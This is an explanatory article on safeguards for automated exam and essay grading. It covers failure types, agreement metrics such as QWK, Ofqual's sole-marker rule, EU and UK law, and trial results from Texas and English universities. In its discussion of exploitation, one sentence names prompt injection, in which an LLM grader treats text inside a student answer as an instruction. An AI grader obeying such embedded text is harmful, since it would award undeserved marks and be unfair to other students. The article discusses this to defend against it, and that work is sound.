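# Safeguards for automatic grading: testing, human review, monitoring and appeals

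## What automatic graders do and how they go wrong

An automatic grader is any software that assigns a mark to a student's answer. Machines have marked multiple-choice papers for decades. The first system to mark free writing, Project Essay Grader, dates from 1966, according to Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024) in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*. Software now also marks short answers, recorded speech and computer programs. Research has focused more on building and tuning these tools than on what their marks mean. In *Breakpoints in iterative development and interdisciplinary collaboration of AI-driven automated assessment*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 studies published since 2010 and found only two that set out to evaluate validity (whether the marks measure the intended skill) and reliability (whether the marks would come out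 the same a second time).

### The kinds of grader

The simplest automatic grader compares the option a student chose with the correct option stored in an answer key and adds a mark if they match. It has no information about the question itself, so if the key lists the wrong option, every student who chose either that option or the correct one gets the wrong mark.

A scoring engine learns from human-marked answers to a single task. *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2024), a page from the state's education department (DESE), describes how this works for essays in the state's school tests. Trained scorers mark thousands of student essays, the system learns from these and is tested on further human-marked essays, and any essay it cannot score goes to a person. Bulut and colleagues divide engines into two families. Feature-based engines measure properties of an essay, from word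 count to indicators of coherence, and use a statistical model to weight the measurements so that the scores match the human marks as closely as possible. Deep-learning engines form their own numerical representation of the text, which is hard to interpret. Both kinds reproduce a statistical relation between texts and marks. If long essays earned high marks in the training set, later essays may gain marks for length. The truth of an essay's claims affects the score only to the extent that the features reflect it.

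An LLM grader doesn't need that training set. Its operator gives a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, the task, the marking criteria and the answer, and asks for a mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) did this with 12 models and practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model received the five official criteria and returned a number for each. Such a grader has the wording of the criteria but no record of how examiners apply them. Further training on marked essays can supply some of that information. The result is then something between an LLM grader and a scoring engine.

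A program grader runs a student's code on prepared inputs and compares the output with the expected output, and the mark depends only on the results. Suppose an exercise asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and every test list contains positive numbers. A function that starts its running maximum at zero will pass every test but give the wrong answer for a list of only negative numbers. Readability and method don't affect the mark unless the teacher adds separate checks for them.

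### The kinds of failure

Scattered error means that some answers get marks that are a little too high and others get marks that are a little too low, with no pattern. For example, two essays that both deserve a 4 might get a 3 and a 5. These errors largely cancel out over a whole school, but they can still change the result of a student near a grade boundary, the mark at which a result changes category, such as from fail to pass. Some of the scatter in LLM graders comes from randomness in the model's output, which an operator can average out by marking each essay several times. Sunkavalli found that this made the marks more consistent but not more accurate.

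Systematic error shifts the grades of a recognisable set of answers in one direction, so averaging does not remove it. Sometimes the direction depends on the quality of the work. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained an LLM on 480 marked essays and ran it on 12,100 others from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The test's raters had sorted these essays into low, medium and high bands. The model placed 42% of the low essays and 27% of the high ones in the medium band. *MADRAG* (2026) describes this tendency towards middle grades as a general trait of LLM graders, and notes that it does most harm where teachers need to identify struggling and exceptional students.

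Systematic errors can also depend on who wrote the essay. Of the essays that the raters had placed in the low band, Gayed's model put 66% of those by Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers in the same band, compared with 48% of those by German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers. Gayed does not attribute the whole gap to bias, because the three bands are coarse and the European writers may have been closer to the top of the low band. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tried to rule out such differences in quality by writing the answers themselves and then rewording them. The instructions told two LLM graders to ignore style, but one took an average of 1.90 points out of ten off essays reworded in informal English, and the other took off 1.20. The penalties in mathematics and programming were small, and most could not be distinguished from chance.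 The models graded the programs by reading the code, which nobody ran. The test was small, with 20 essay questions, and newer models have since overtaken the two it used. An argumentative essay may also be less good after it is rewritten in slang.

A technical breakdown is a fault in the systems that handle answers and marks, such as a wrong file or a lost page, and it can produce a mark unrelated to the answer. In Massachusetts in 2025, what the state called a temporary technical issue led to wrong marks on roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report. A teacher in Lowell noticed that some marks did not fit the essays, and the district's assistant superintendent raised one essay's mark from 0 to 6 out of 7.

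Such failures can happen without artificial intelligence. In 2000 National Computer Systems (NCS), the company that scored Minnesota's basic-skills mathematics test, produced more than 47,000 wrong scores using an ordinary answer key. *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes* (Bowman, 2000) reported that 7,930 students were told they had failed when they had passed, and that 54 final-year students were wrongly denied diplomas. An early count in CBS News' *The Test That Failed* had put the number kept from graduating as high as 336. The company's president told CBS News that the order of some questions had changed during formatting, and that staff had corrected the key for only one of the test's two versions.

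The matching software worked correctly, but 6 of the 68 entries in its answer key were wrong. *Can Testers Pass the Test?* (Frank, 2001), an entry in the Congressional Record, includes a New York Times investigation that describes how the error was found. Martin Swaden's daughter had failed by a single answer, and he asked to see her paper so that he could help her study. State officials gave him an appointment only after he threatened to sue. Question 41 showed a split-rail fence and asked which parts were parallel. She had chosen two horizontal rails, but the key paired a rail with an upright post. The testing firm, NCS, had promised quality checks in its bid but left out two that would have caught the error. It later agreed to pay students up to $7 million (Los Angeles Times, *Testing Firm to Pay for Errors in Scoring*, 2002). Running the papers through the scanner again would have returned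 the same wrong scores, so someone had to read the questions to find the error.

Exploitation means gaining marks through a weakness in the grader rather than through the skill the task is meant to test. For example, a student can exploit a program grader by submitting code that only prints the outputs the tests expect. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) changed as much as a quarter of a response and found that the deep-learning essay graders of the time still gave high marks. LLM graders have introduced a new weakness, prompt injection, in which the model treats text in an answer as an instruction.

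A safeguard that works against one of these failures may do nothing about another. Comparing the grader with human markers before use measures scattered error, and it also reveals systematic error if someone breaks the results down by student group and level of work. Routing rules, which send some answers to a human marker, can then catch some of the remaining scattered error, especially near grade boundaries. A trial on honest answers from past years reveals little about exploitation, because those answers contain few tricks. Detecting exploitation requires adversarial testing, in which staff try to get undeserved marks before students can, and later monitoring for suspicious answers. Monitoring during use also protects against breakdowns, which can begin the day after a flawless trial, and against drift, a change over time in how the grader marks or in what students write. Appeals bring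 out individual mistakes of every kind, though rarely those in the student's favour. Limits on what the grader may decide alone reduce the damage from all these failures.

### Measuring agreement

Trials of a grader usually rest on a few summary figures. Exact agreement is the share of answers to which two markers give the same mark:

Exact agreement = (answers with identical marks) ÷ (all answers)

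The agreement rate is simple to understand, but it is also easy to inflate. If most essays in a set earned a 3, a program that gave every essay a 3 would look competent. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) notes that agreement can reach 60% or more this way.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for chance and counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a gap of four marks weighs sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The usual definition, as in *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025), sets the disagreement observed against the disagreement that chance would produce. Without a constant that cancels out, it is:

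QWK = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j)] ÷ [Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j)]

O(i, j) is the number of answers to which the person gave mark i and the machine mark j. E(i, j) is the number to expect if the two markers used each mark as often as they did but paired them at random. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is what the program that always awards a 3 would get. Negative values are possible. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the manual for a software package that evaluates scoring engines, gives a form that is easier to work by hand:

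QWK = 2 × Cov(M, H) ÷ [Var(H) + Var(M) + (mean of M − mean of H)²]

H stands for the human marks and M for the machine's. Var is the variance, the average squared difference between a marker's marks and their mean. Cov is the covariance, the average product of the two markers' differences from their own means.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) measures whether the machine is generous or harsh overall:

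SMD = (mean of M − mean of H) ÷ s

Here s is the spread of the marks. RSMTool can calculate it in several ways, and the example below uses the square root of the average of the two variances. A positive SMD means the machine gives higher marks than the person on average.

Suppose that a person and a machine mark ten answers out of 6:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
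| Person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Machine | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Difference | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The marks are identical on five of the ten answers, so exact agreement is 50%, and they are within one mark on nine. Both means are 3.0, so the SMD is 0. Both variances are 3.6 and the covariance is 2.6, so QWK = 5.2 ÷ 7.2 = 0.72. On average the machine is neither harsh nor lenient, but it gave answer 8 a mark of 1 instead of 5. Its QWK is still slightly above the 0.702 that Gayed's model reached on the TOEFL bands.

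Correcting that one mark to 5 raises QWK to 0.94, as it should, but worsens the SMD from 0 to 0.21. The average had looked perfect because the four marks taken from one student offset the extra mark given to each of four others. In a larger set, a single error may barely change QWK either. In a set of a thousand answers, made from a hundred copies of the corrected table, one error like that on answer 8 lowers QWK from 0.944 to 0.942. Someone therefore has to look at the largest disagreements one by one.

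QWK has other weaknesses. It depends on the scale and the distribution of marks, as *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes, so values from different exams are hard to compare. An acceptable overall QWK can also hide poor results for one group of students. Bulut and colleagues report on a 2021 competition to mark reading answers from a national survey of American pupils. Entrants averaged a QWK of about 0.78 on one question, but for English learners the SMD between machine and human marks averaged 0.18, which they considered large enough to investigate. Correlation, another common measure, doesn't show how harsh or lenient a grader is. The 12 models in Sunkavalli's study all had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

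### The comparison with human marking

All these figures take the human mark as the standard, but human markers also disagree. At least two raters marked each TOEFL essay in Gayed's collection, and a third stepped in when they differed by more than a point. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found human markers inconsistent by one point so often that it also counted marks within a point as agreement. Conditions in large marking centres can be worse. In the investigation that Frank reprinted, a former NCS scorer recalled that when a supervisor explained that a certain response deserved a 2, a colleague gasped that she had marked hundreds of them as 1, and nobody suggested going back over them. The company's chief executive dismissed such stories as aberrations that supervisors had probably caught.

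Because human marks contain errors, even a machine that always gave the true mark would have a QWK below 1. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates the highest attainable QWK using classical test theory, which treats every mark as a true mark plus an error. Agreement between two human markers, the usual benchmark, can understate this limit because both markers make errors and a perfect machine would not. With correlations, which are simpler to calculate, if two equally reliable markers correlate at 0.64, an error-free marker would correlate with either of them at 0.80, the square root of 0.64. For an agency that wants to replace one human marker, Uto proposes a lower target, which is the QWK of a machine whose errors are as large as a person's.

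A fair trial therefore needs at least two independent human marks on the same answers. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) used two human graders and counted how often an LLM's total fell between theirs. Sunkavalli compared LLMs with human raters on ASAP, a public collection of essays with marks from two trained raters. The two raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient LLMs differed by 15 to 33%. Eleven models will spread more widely than two people, but after allowing for that, Sunkavalli still estimated that the variation among the models was 8 to 15 times that among trained raters. On three of the four essay sets, a second trained person was also the more accurate marker.

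## Deciding what the grader may decide alone

How accurate a grader needs to be depends on what its marks are used for. Giving a practice essay a 3 instead of a 4 does little harm, but the same error on a school-leaving exam may keep a student from getting a diploma. A school or exam board therefore has to decide the grader's role before it plans a trial, since the role determines which errors matter and who can catch them.

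### Five roles

A grader has the least authority when it only gives practice feedback. A student submits a draft and gets a mark and some comments, and nobody records the result. Students can get feedback on four drafts in an evening, which few teachers could provide. Errors still do some harm. For example, if the grader rewards length, students learn to write long essays. Practice marks can also start to count without anyone deciding that they should, as when a teacher glances at them while choosing who moves up a set. Nobody has tested the marks for that purpose.

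In a checking role, people mark every answer and the grader marks the same answers separately. Where the two marks differ widely, another person reads the answer. The grader cannot change a result by itself, so most of its errors only add to examiners' work. However, it misses any error that it shares with the people it checks. If examiners undervalue informal English, a scoring engine trained on their marks will probably agree with them and not flag the answers. Checking is defensible even for the highest stakes, provided that a disagreement leads to a fresh reading and never to an automatic change.

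A grader may also propose a mark for a person to confirm or change. Suppose 30 essays take ten minutes each to mark, and confirming a proposed mark takes two. The teacher saves four hours, but can't read an essay as carefully in two minutes as in ten. If the teacher reads every essay in full, most of the saving disappears. Otherwise, the grader is in effect marking alone. Proposing marks suits coursework that a teacher can revisit during the term. For a final exam, it requires evidence that the people confirming the marks correct the wrong ones. A later section covers how often reviewers correct a machine.

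A grader with still more authority marks alone, except for answers that routing rules send to people. This removes most of the cost and delay of human marking, and examiners spend their hours on blank, strange or borderline answers. The rules miss some errors, such as when the grader gives an ordinary-looking essay the wrong mark with high confidence. In Massachusetts, it took a teacher to notice the faulty marks of 2025. This role is defensible for large tests that repeat similar tasks every year, if the agency has tested the grader on those tasks and students can get a re-mark.

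Finally, the grader can mark everything alone. This suits multiple-choice papers and programming exercises, where someone can specify a correct answer in advance. Marks come back at once, and identical answers get identical marks. But a mistake in the answer key affects every student, as it did in Minnesota, and no marker is there to notice it. For questions with fixed answers, this role is acceptable even in high-stakes exams, so long as a person independently works through the questions and checks the key. For essays, it is hard to defend except for practice.

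### England: no AI as sole marker

The Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual) oversees England's main school exams, the GCSEs and A levels, and many vocational qualifications. In September 2023 it wrote to all of the awarding organisations it regulates, about 240 bodies that issue some 11 million certificates a year, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its rules. It explained why in a policy paper (Ofqual, 2024).

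Ofqual's rules don't allow AI to be the sole marker, partly because they require human judgement in marking decisions and define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from one awarding organisation, quotes that wording and applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Ofqual also considers that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair, and it wants more evidence before it relaxes the rule.

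The policy does not cover all computer-based marking. Ofqual does not count such marking as AI if human experts have fixed the marking rules and the system cannot adapt beyond them. A multiple-choice key plainly meets both conditions, and a grader that runs fixed tests on programs should too. A feature-based scoring engine is harder to classify, because people choose what it measures but the weights come from a statistical model.

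Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post by two of its staff, restated the position in January and called AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It also warned that the evidence for a machine's mark may be unreliable or missing, which matters because students in England can challenge a mark and have it reviewed. In the same week, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told a parliamentary committee that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*.

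Not all of these reasons apply equally to every grader. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), the working paper behind the blog post, compares four types of system. A classical feature-based engine is the only type where experts can fully interpret how a mark came about and designers can control which features count. The builders of an engine trained only on marked answers also know exactly what data went into it. For most LLMs, nobody outside the developer can establish this. Opacity is therefore a strong objection to an LLM grader and a fairly weak one to an older engine. The requirement for human judgement applies equally to every grader, and better technology alone won't satisfy it.

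Williamson's working paper does not treat the rule as final. It accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking in high-stakes exams, given the right conditions and safeguards, but rejects a general case for it. Each qualification needs its own evidence, specific to its candidates, skills and question types, and agreement with human marks is not enough by itself. Exams that set similar tasks to similar candidates every year are the most likely to justify the effort of gathering that evidence.

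The uses that Ofqual regards as promising keep people as the primary markers. They include quality assurance of human marking and the training of new examiners. Bauckham gave MPs the example of detecting unexpected patterns in an examiner's marks, and Williamson mentions identifying answers that are likely to be atypical. These uses require less evidence because the grader has less influence on the result. Williamson also warns that if machines do more of the marking, in the long term fewer people will know how to mark, and so fewer will be able to supervise the machines.

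Ofqual's revised policy, published on 16 July 2026, puts more emphasis on innovation and growth but keeps the rule on marking. The announcement, reproduced by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf pupils, in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, described the regulatory approach as unchanged. Industry would like more freedom. RM, which is adding AI marking to its assessment platform, observed in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow.

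The word "sole" in the rule is difficult to apply. A teacher who glances at a chatbot's mark and enters it has taken part in the marking, at least formally. Williamson uses the stricter phrase "sole or primary marker" but does not say how much human involvement is enough, and calls this a key regulatory question.

That gap has already caused a public argument about coursework, which teachers mark in their own schools. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large exam boards, allows teachers to use AI tools in marking. Schools must make sure that teachers do not rely on these tools alone, according to Haileybury Turnford's *JCQ updated AI rules and guidance May 2025* (2025), a school's summary of the rules. In November 2026 Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's, a London school that bans AI marking, called the guidance preposterous. His main complaints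 were that teachers may use any tool they like, that they have had no training, and that there is no evidence that a mainstream chatbot can mark coursework, according to Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report that credits The Mail on Sunday. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports the JCQ's reply that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking and that expert oversight must remain.

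The reply deals with responsibility but not accuracy. The same is true of the advice in *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from the vocational awarding body City & Guilds, which holds assessors fully accountable for marks they give with AI help. A teacher who is accountable for a mark may still have no way of knowing whether the chatbot marks certain pupils harshly. A school that permits such tools should at least choose one, compare its marks with those of the school's own teachers, and require teachers to decide on a mark before they see the tool's.

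### The American alternative

In Texas, by contrast, a scoring engine alone has marked most written answers in state tests since the 2023–24 school year, while people read roughly a quarter. The Texas Education Agency expected the change to save $15 million to $20 million a year because it would need far fewer temporary scorers. Massachusetts also lets an engine mark most essays.

Another argument for automatic grading is that human scorers get tired and change their standards over a long marking season. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement from the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, argues on these grounds that AI marking should be compared with existing marking, not with perfection. That is a fair point, and double marking exists because human marking is inconsistent. The association's evidence is weaker. It describes a project, without naming it or the type of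 question, in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of answers, with low-confidence answers going to people. At 91% agreement, up to 900 answers in every 10,000 get a mark that differs from the benchmark, and the statement does not show how many of those the human reviewers saw.

State tests also suit automatic grading better than A levels do. The answers are short, the tasks recur in similar form, and the results are often used as averages for schools and districts, where scattered errors mostly cancel out. But some Texas pupils need to pass state tests to graduate, and an error in their own score could stop them even if the averages are accurate. A-level grades decide university places within days of their release, so even a successful challenge can come too late.

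Each approach has a drawback that its defenders tend to leave out. England pays for thousands of examiners whose own marks contain errors, and its rule does not by itself reduce those errors. Texas accepts that no person will read most answers unless somebody asks for a re-mark. The English choice is easier to justify where a single grade decides a young person's next step and the grader is an LLM that nobody can inspect. The Texan choice is reasonable for a short writing task in a yearly state test, marked by an engine with years of evidence behind it, if asking for a re-mark is easy.

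### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act regulates the grader as a product and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the decision about the student, so complying with one does not ensure compliance with the other.

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems intended "to evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk, including when those outcomes steer a student's learning. This covers scoring engines and LLM graders at every level of education. It may also cover a practice tool that chooses a pupil's next exercises, since that is a way of steering learning. The Act does not count software that only executes rules written by people as AI, so an ordinary answer key is not affected.

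Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that do not materially influence a decision. One of its conditions closely fits the checking role. It covers systems that detect deviations from earlier patterns of decision-making and do not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's recitals give the example of software that compares a teacher's marks with that teacher's usual grading pattern and flags anomalies. A supplier that relies on the exception must document its reasons, and a system that profiles people can never qualify. A grader that proposes marks will rarely qualify, because its purpose is to influence the mark.

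For a high-risk grader, Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse a mark. Most of the duties of a school or exam board, which the Act calls a deployer, are in Article 26. It must:

- follow the supplier's instructions for use;
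- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the supplier if it presents a risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell students that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

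Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A school that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a grader may take on the supplier's much heavier obligations, because Article 25 transfers them to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 86 gives students a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An exam board should be able to tell the student whether a person read the answer, what the machine contributed, and how the mark relates to the criteria. A number and a confidence score would not be enough, but the board does not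 have to publish the model.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include education. Boards buying a grader now will probably still be using it then, so they should write the documentation and logging requirements into the contract.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A mark that denies someone a qualification very likely has such an effect, but a practice mark does not. The article allows such decisions only where they are necessary for a contract, where a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or where the person gives explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for a school because pupils can hardly refuse. Where a board relies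 on contract or consent, students must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Boards must also give students meaningful information about the logic involved.

A mark can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it off. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires the person overseeing a decision to have the authority and competence to change it, and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a machine's mark could count as the decision if teachers nearly always adopt it.

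Britain has loosened its version of this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant, solely automated decisions on more legal grounds, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health information. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

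UK data law could therefore permit an exam mark that Ofqual's rules forbid, and an English exam board must obey both. A university awarding its own degrees is outside Ofqual's remit, so the limits come from data law and the university's own regulations.

For practical purposes, human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer reads the student's answer, knows the criteria, has time to form a judgement and can change the mark without asking permission. The review has to happen before the result takes effect. A later appeal is a separate protection and does not turn an automated decision into a human one. Approving a spreadsheet of totals meets almost none of these conditions. A board that expects to defend its process should record how long reviewers spend on each answer and how often they change the mark.

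### Choosing a role

Within the limits of the law, what the grader may decide alone depends on the stakes, whether anyone can correct a wrong mark in time, and how far people can specify a good answer in advance. The table gives a starting point for each combination and assumes that the grader has passed a trial on the same kind of task. For qualifications that Ofqual regulates, its rule overrides every entry that lets an AI grader mark written work alone.

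| What depends on the mark | Can someone correct it in time? | Fixed answers and tested code | Short written answers | Essays and open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: practice only | Not needed; the student can ignore it | Grader marks everything | Grader marks everything | Grader gives feedback, labelled as a machine's |
| A small part of a course grade | Yes, the teacher can re-mark during the term | Grader marks everything; teacher checks the key or tests | Grader marks alone; unusual and low-confidence answers go to the teacher | Teacher decides on a mark, then compares it with the grader's proposal |
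| Mainly averages for schools or districts | Usually, if results come out before anyone acts on them | Grader marks everything; a second person checks the key | Grader marks alone with routing | Grader marks alone with routing and an easy re-mark |
| A pass, a diploma or entry to a course | Sometimes, through an appeal | Grader marks everything; a second person works through the questions | Person marks; grader checks | Person marks; grader checks |
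| A place or licence with a fixed deadline | Rarely | As above, and staff read a sample of papers before release | Person marks; grader checks before release | Two people mark independently; grader checks before release |

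## Checking accuracy and fairness before use

A trial compares the grader's marks with human marks on the same answers before any of its marks count. It should use the same task, marking criteria and kind of students as real use. The people running the trial should write down what result the grader needs to pass before they see any results, because a disappointing figure is easy to excuse afterwards.

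### Running the trial

The grader should be tested on real student answers to the task it will grade. Last year's scripts will do if the question is the same. Otherwise, a pilot class has to write some. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how the grader would perform on a whole class, but it will contain few very good or very bad answers. It helps to add more of these and report their results separately, since mixing them in would distort the overall figures.

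Two people then mark every answer blind, without seeing each other's mark or the machine's. If their marks differ widely, a more experienced marker decides the final mark. The team keeps both original marks because the gap between them is the benchmark for the machine. Dropping the answers that people disagreed about would distort this benchmark. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, describes a similar problem. The answers available for retraining the scoring engine were mostly ones on which two raters had agreed, so human agreement looked falsely high until the analysts used a larger sample.

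Part of the collection has to be a test set that nobody uses to build or adjust the grader. Texas used 70% of its marked answers to train the engine, 15% to combine the outputs of its two models, and 15% to test the result. An LLM grader needs a test set too, because someone has to choose the wording of its prompt. If a team tries 27 prompts on the same essays, the best prompt's score will be partly due to luck, and that prompt will probably do a little worse on new essays.

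The team can now calculate how closely the machine's marks match each person's, and how closely the two people's marks match each other. It then repeats the comparison for each student group, each level of work and the answers near each grade boundary. At a boundary, the most useful figures are simple counts of how many students pass with the human marker but fail with the machine, and how many do the opposite.

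The breakdown by level of work is easy to get wrong. An essay that got 78 from one marker probably had some luck, so any other marker, human or machine, will on average give it less. If a team sorts essays by one person's marks and compares the machine with that same person, even a perfect machine will seem to pull marks towards the middle. It is better to sort the essays by the first marker's marks and compare the machine with a second marker. If the essays that the first marker put above 70 average 74 from that marker, 71 from the second marker and 66 from the machine, the drop from 74 to 71 is expected from any competent marker, but the further five marks are a fault in the machine.

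### The usual thresholds

In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of ETS, an American testing organisation, published limits that many testing agencies rely on. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) lists these limits and two later additions.

| Measure | Limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between machine and person | At least 0.70 | Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) |
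| QWK compared with two people | No more than 0.10 below theirs | Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) |
| SMD | Between −0.15 and 0.15 | Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) |
| Exact agreement compared with two people | No more than about 5 percentage points below theirs | Testing companies' trials (2014–15) |
| Spread of human marks ÷ spread of machine marks | Between 2/3 and 1.5 | Wang and von Davier (2014) |

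A trial needs both a fixed minimum QWK and a limit on how far the machine can fall below the agreement between two people. If two people reach 0.90, a machine at 0.72 passes the fixed minimum but is a much worse marker than a second person. If two people reach only 0.60, a machine at 0.55 is nearly as good as they are, but none of the three is reliable enough for an important decision.

The limits are set by convention and are the same whatever the stakes of the test. They also allow a good deal of error, as the Texas results show. In the spring 2024 tests, two raters each marked an essay from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar. The pupil's score was the sum of the two raters' marks, with a maximum of 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions. For each of the eight essay questions, the agency compared the engine with human raters on a random sample of roughly 30,000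 to 42,000 essays. QWK on the summed scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, and the average marks never differed by more than 0.10 standard deviations. Every question passed, yet the engine's score exactly matched the human one on only 49 to 61% of essays and was at least two points away on 7 to 13%.

QWK was high because it penalises one-point misses very lightly when scores spread widely. Wood and colleagues quote a testing company's observation that engines whose scores are often one point off can have a good QWK but poor exact agreement. Texas set no limit for exact agreement on the summed scores because each sum combines both raters' marks, which leaves no second human sum for comparison. Single raters' marks can be compared, and the engine did well on those. Two people gave the same mark to 60 to 74% of essays, depending on the question, and the engine's two models matched a person on 60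 to 76%. The low exact agreement therefore comes largely from the difficulty of marking these essays consistently, which affects people too, but a one-point difference can still leave a pupil below a boundary.

An engine can also pass with the wrong pattern of marks. On ideas in the fifth-grade essay, the human average was 1.73 and the engine's was 1.75, with a QWK of 0.86. But people gave 47% of these essays a 0, while the engine gave a 0 to only 38% and gave twice as many 1s as people did. In seventh grade, one of the engine's two models marked conventions too high by 0.23 standard deviations, well over the limit. The other marked slightly low, and the sum of their marks passed. Plotting the human and engine marks side by side would reveal both problems.

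Finally, the agency excluded answers that the engine or a rater had given a condition code, which marks something unusual such as a blank or copied answer. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring how well an engine applies the criteria, but they need a separate check.

### Results for groups of students

The Texas Education Agency repeated the comparison for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and White pupils, for economically disadvantaged pupils, and for emergent bilingual pupils, who are still learning English. All eight essay questions stayed within the limits for every group. Across these questions, average QWK in each group was between 0.87 and 0.89 for ideas and between 0.82 and 0.84 for conventions, and no average SMD was larger than 0.04. The only question to fail was a tenth-grade short-answer question, on which exact agreement was 5.5 points below the human figure for boys and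 5.8 points below it for emergent bilingual pupils. The limit was 5.25 points.

These are good results, and the samples are large enough to trust them, but averages over eight questions can hide a problem with one. On third-grade conventions, the engine scored White pupils 0.15 standard deviations lower than human graders did, which is right at the limit, and Latino pupils 0.08 lower. The published groups also leave out pupils with disabilities, and about a tenth of pupils belong to none of the three racial and ethnic groups.

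Exact agreement by itself is a poor measure of fairness. Exact agreement on ideas was 57% for emergent bilingual pupils and 51% for White pupils, though QWK was the same for both. A likely reason is that more of the emergent bilingual pupils' essays got a 0, which is an easy mark to agree on. A school that compared only exact agreement might conclude that the engine marks these pupils more accurately.

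These comparisons can't reveal a bias that the engine shares with its raters. Wood and colleagues quote a 2002 review warning that complete agreement with a rater may even be a sign of such a bias. Rewording the same answers, as Jadhav and colleagues did, can expose it.

### LLM graders and university essays

Two 2026 studies found much weaker agreement on university essays for general-purpose LLMs, which, unlike the Texas engine, had not been trained on thousands of marked answers.

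For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a project led by Cambridge, 125 psychology students at three English universities volunteered 761 essays that already had official marks. Three LLMs marked them: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tried 27 prompts for each model on 153 of the essays, applied the best ones to all 761, and combined the three models' marks in a weighted average. Depending on the model and the university, the AI and human marks fell in the same degree class for 35 to 65% of essays. The combined marks did as follows:

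| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap (marks out of 100) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The figure was below 0.70 at every university. Cambridge's was close to the agreement expected between two human markers, but that expectation is based on the sector in general, not on second marks for these essays. The final results include the 153 essays used to choose the prompts, which probably makes the models look slightly more accurate than they are.

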